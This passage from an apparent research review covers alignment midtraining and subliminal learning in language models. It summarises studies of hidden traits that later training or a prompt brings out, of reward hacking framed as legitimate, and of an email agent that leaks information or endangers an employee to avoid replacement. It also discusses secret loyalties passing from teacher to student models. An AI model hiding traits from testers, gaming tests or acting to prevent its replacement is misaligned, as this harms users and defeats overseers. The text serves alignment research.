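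Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested a value that people hold, compassion for animals. A model trained on 3,000 documents scored 77% on their 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for instruction tuning. However, a model that had only learned what compassionate people say might also do well on such a test. Showing that the model had become more compassionate would require measuring its choices in tasks where nobody has raised the subject of animals.

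### When the effect fades

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the result of Tice and colleagues with a more capable model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs, another on 230,000 about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, without any safety training.

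The copies still differed in the expected order on the multiple-choice scenarios, but by less than Tice and colleagues had found. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the copy that had read about aligned AIs and the one that had read about misaligned AIs scored about the same. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about misaligned AIs did better. When the three copies carried out tasks on their own and had chances to cheat or break rules secretly, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

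One possible explanation is that both sets of documents made the model more sensitive to questions of alignment, whatever the AI in the story chose. Another is that the model was trained on too few of these documents. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of them, roughly a sixteenth of what each of Tice and colleagues' models received. Either way, the result shows that training on descriptions of a behaviour doesn't reliably instil it. It also suggests that multiple-choice scenarios resembling the documents can exaggerate how much a model's behaviour has changed.

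### Knowledge that stays hidden until later training

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a model learning about a behaviour without adopting it. The researchers invented three characters, each with two unrelated traits. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Quanquer is fascinated by quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. The researchers trained models on 1,000 documents about a character, mixed with ordinary web text.

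After this training, the models showed the second trait of each pair in 0% of their answers. The researchers then trained them on 1,000 question-and-answer examples of the first trait alone. The second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. A model trained in this step only to show an interest in quantum mechanics began to say its goal was to subjugate humanity. Models given the same question-and-answer training without the documents didn't show the second trait.

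The effect was fairly specific. When the researchers trained the Quanquer model to be interested in chemistry or AI instead of quantum mechanics, the wish to conquer humanity appeared in at most 10% of answers. Even without further training, a system prompt telling the model to show the first trait brought out the second in 45% to 56% of answers, depending on the character.

The traits could also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a new character that discourages friendships and recommends whisky. They trained a model on both sets of documents, then taught it to explain science like a rubber duck. The model then recommended whisky in 64% of relevant answers. No document mentioned rubber ducks and whisky together, so reading them one at a time wouldn't have revealed the connection.

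This only partly supports the separation claim. The models learned enough about the characters to imitate them later but at first showed no sign of doing so, which suggests that a model can know about a disposition without having it. But training on a related trait ended that separation. Under the proposal, developers still have to train the assistant to be helpful. If the documents about human values often describe helpful people as religious or patriotic, that training might bring out those values too.

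The danger is probably smaller with realistic text. Each invented character had little more than two traits, whereas real descriptions of helpful people would include many people whose values conflict. The effects of those values might partly cancel out, although the experiments don't test this.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that documents can also determine what a model learns from examples of good behaviour. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that explained a taste in cheese by a preference for affordable things, and another on documents that explained the same taste by a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for instance. The first copy came to favour affordable options in art and transport, while the second agreed more often with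 pro-American political positions. Copies trained on the documents but not the conversations showed these values less strongly.

The researchers used the same method to reduce harmful actions by a model working as a company's email agent. In the test, the model discovers that the company may replace it and can prevent this by leaking information or endangering an employee. Training on documents that explained the intended behaviour, and then on example conversations, lowered the average rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone lowered the rate nearly as much.

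Documents can help to specify an assistant's motive, which should encourage developers who want it to have a single one. But developers also can't assume that the assistant's knowledge has no effect on its motives. The same examples of helpful behaviour fit a wish to do what the user intends, a wish for approval and a sense of duty. What the assistant has read about why people help one another may influence which of these it acquires.

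### A changed opinion with little behind it

In the studies so far, the documents added something new. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) instead tried to use documents to break the model's existing connection between cheating and bad character, which presumably produces emergent misalignment in models that learn to cheat. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find flaws in their tests.

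The documents led the model to describe reward hacking more favourably, keep to this view in debates, and approve more of its own cheating. The researchers then trained it on 103 coding problems with faulty tests until it cheated almost every time. Its misalignment score, an average of ten measures that included willingness to frame a colleague, ended between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs with the documents and between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs without them. The documents had made the misalignment worse, even though giving the model a similar message in an inoculation prompt prevented it.

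Creating a new connection was easier. Jose and Stastny trained the same base model on about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it appealed to consequences much more often when justifying its answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the training to cheat had this effect alone.

The study used one model and one set of coding problems, and more or better documents might have worked. Still, the result means that developers can't confirm the separation by asking the model. A model could give the right answers about its motives and about what people value, and later training could still push its behaviour in a direction that those answers gave no reason to expect. Developers would need to test the model again after each stage of training.

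These studies suggest that the content of training documents can shift a model's dispositions but doesn't always. The effect seems to depend on whether the documents describe the assistant, what connections the model already has, and what training follows. A model may therefore still be able to learn about values without acquiring them, but this takes more than careful wording in the documents.

### Is subliminal learning too fragile to matter?

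Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as an unstable artifact of particular training settings. Its sensitivity to those settings makes accidental transfer less likely, but does much less to support the inspection claim.

If the same number lists have no effect in one training run and pass on a strong preference in another, no reviewer can tell from the lists alone whether they are safe. Researchers don't have the reliable rule that inspection would need for predicting which combinations of data, model and settings pass on a trait.

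The effect also depends on context, since a student's preference for wolves largely disappeared when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. Nief and colleagues found that the shared text doesn't have to be a system prompt, since students could also acquire a preference when the assistant's introduction was at the start of the user's message. This placement sometimes strengthened the effect.

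A trait that depends on context can still reach ordinary users, because a company often deploys a model with the same introduction it used in training. The company's testers could also miss the trait and approve the model if they try it without the introduction. Hahm and colleagues' characters pose a similar problem, because the second trait stayed hidden until training or a prompt brought out the first.

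The strongest objection is that most experiments concern simple traits. Having a favourite animal requires no judgement, whereas acting on a value such as fairness requires weighing it against other values and applying it to unfamiliar cases. *Beyond Owls* addresses this objection because the most worrying kinds of misalignment are also complicated. A model with a secret loyalty, for example, would behave well except when it saw a chance to promote a particular person or government. Such traits are hard to produce and measure reliably, so the paper tests substitutes and finds that skills, a conditional habit and a tendency to cheat can pass at least partly from teacher to student.

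These substitutes are more complicated than a love of owls, but none of them is a value. Answering in French after a female name doesn't involve weighing one thing against another. The misaligned students come closer to showing values, because they gave harmful answers to varied questions, but a general tendency to behave badly may be simpler than a set of values that includes exceptions and priorities. There is good evidence that models can pick up isolated dispositions from data that looks clean, but very little that an assistant could acquire a full human value system this way.

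How much this matters depends on how strictly one interprets the proposal. A liking for owls would break the rule that the assistant has only one motive, but it would rarely affect anyone. A slight bias towards one political party could do real damage in a system with millions of users, and such a bias seems no more complicated than some of the preferences that have already passed between models.

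### Comparing a teacher that holds a value with one that describes it

The experiments on subliminal learning mostly compare a teacher that has a preference with one that doesn't. A more useful experiment for the proposal would test whether a teacher that only describes or predicts a preference also passes it on. If it does, any model that knows enough about human values to write about them might pass those values to its copies. If it doesn't, developers could use a writer that understands the values but doesn't hold them.

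Researchers could test this by making three teachers from the same base model. They could train a "holding" teacher to act on a value, such as choosing frankness over tact, in its own decisions. They could train a "describing" teacher to predict the choices of a group of people who prefer frankness, and check that its own decisions hadn't changed. A "neutral" teacher would get similar training on an unrelated subject. All three would then write number lists and paraphrase the same neutral sentences, and a separate fresh copy of the base model would train on each teacher's output.

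The researchers would need to measure two things in every student: how accurately it predicts the group's choices, and how often it chooses frankness itself. If d is the rate at which a student chooses frankness, then

ρ = (d_describing − d_neutral) / (d_holding − d_neutral)

compares the effect of describing the value with the effect of holding it. Suppose the students of the neutral, holding and describing teachers choose frankness 20%, 60% and 24% of the time. Then ρ is 4/40, or 0.1, so describing the value passes on a tenth as much of the disposition as holding it. A result near zero would support the separation claim, and a result near one would be a serious problem for it.

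The comparison needs another control because the teacher that prefers frankness and the teacher that only describes that preference have both learned about frankness, and a student might pick up only the topic. The researchers could train another teacher to prefer frankness while predicting the choices of people who prefer tact. If its student became franker, the likely cause would be the teacher's own preference, whereas a shift toward tact would likely come from the preference it had learned to describe. Picking up the topic alone wouldn't explain either change.

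The closest experiment comes from Amjith and colleagues. Besides teachers prompted to love or hate something, they made teachers prompted only to think about it. One prompt told the teacher that owls were always on its mind and that it should fill its answers with owls, but didn't say that it liked them.

Teachers that only thought about owls or the colour crimson still affected their students. These students' representations of unrelated images shifted towards the trait about as much as those of students whose teachers loved or hated it. Students of all three kinds of teacher also gave the trait a higher probability than the original model did, both when asked for a favourite and when asked what they hate.

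The students' weights distinguished the attitudes better. Amjith and colleagues extended the weight comparison described earlier to phrases such as "love owl" and "hate owl". For 18 of the 19 students of hating teachers, the "hate" phrase matched better than the "love" phrase.

This experiment still doesn't compare holding a value with describing it. A teacher that thinks about owls isn't predicting what owl lovers would choose, and none of the teachers had to understand anyone else's preferences. The other studies discussed so far don't make this comparison either, though someone may have made it elsewhere.

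The result is hard to predict. According to the steering account, a teacher passes on a trait when the trait changes its activations while it writes numbers. A teacher trained to predict the behavior of frank people might have much the same change in activations as a frank teacher, and its students could then become franker. But if the change occurs only when the teacher is asked about frank people, its number lists would pass on little or none of the trait. Researchers could get an early indication before training any students by comparing how each teacher's activations differ from the base model's when the models are asked for numbers.

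The result might also depend on whether the student learns from sampled text or from the teacher's full probabilities. Amjith and colleagues trained only on sampled replies and suggest that a teacher's attitude might transfer better through its probabilities, so the test is worth running with both.

Finally, a student may choose frankness because it has come to prefer it, or because it has come to believe that users do. The researchers could distinguish these cases by telling the student that its user likes tact. A student with only a mistaken belief should then change its behaviour, like the assistant that switches from apples to oranges, while a student that has acquired the preference should be slower to change.
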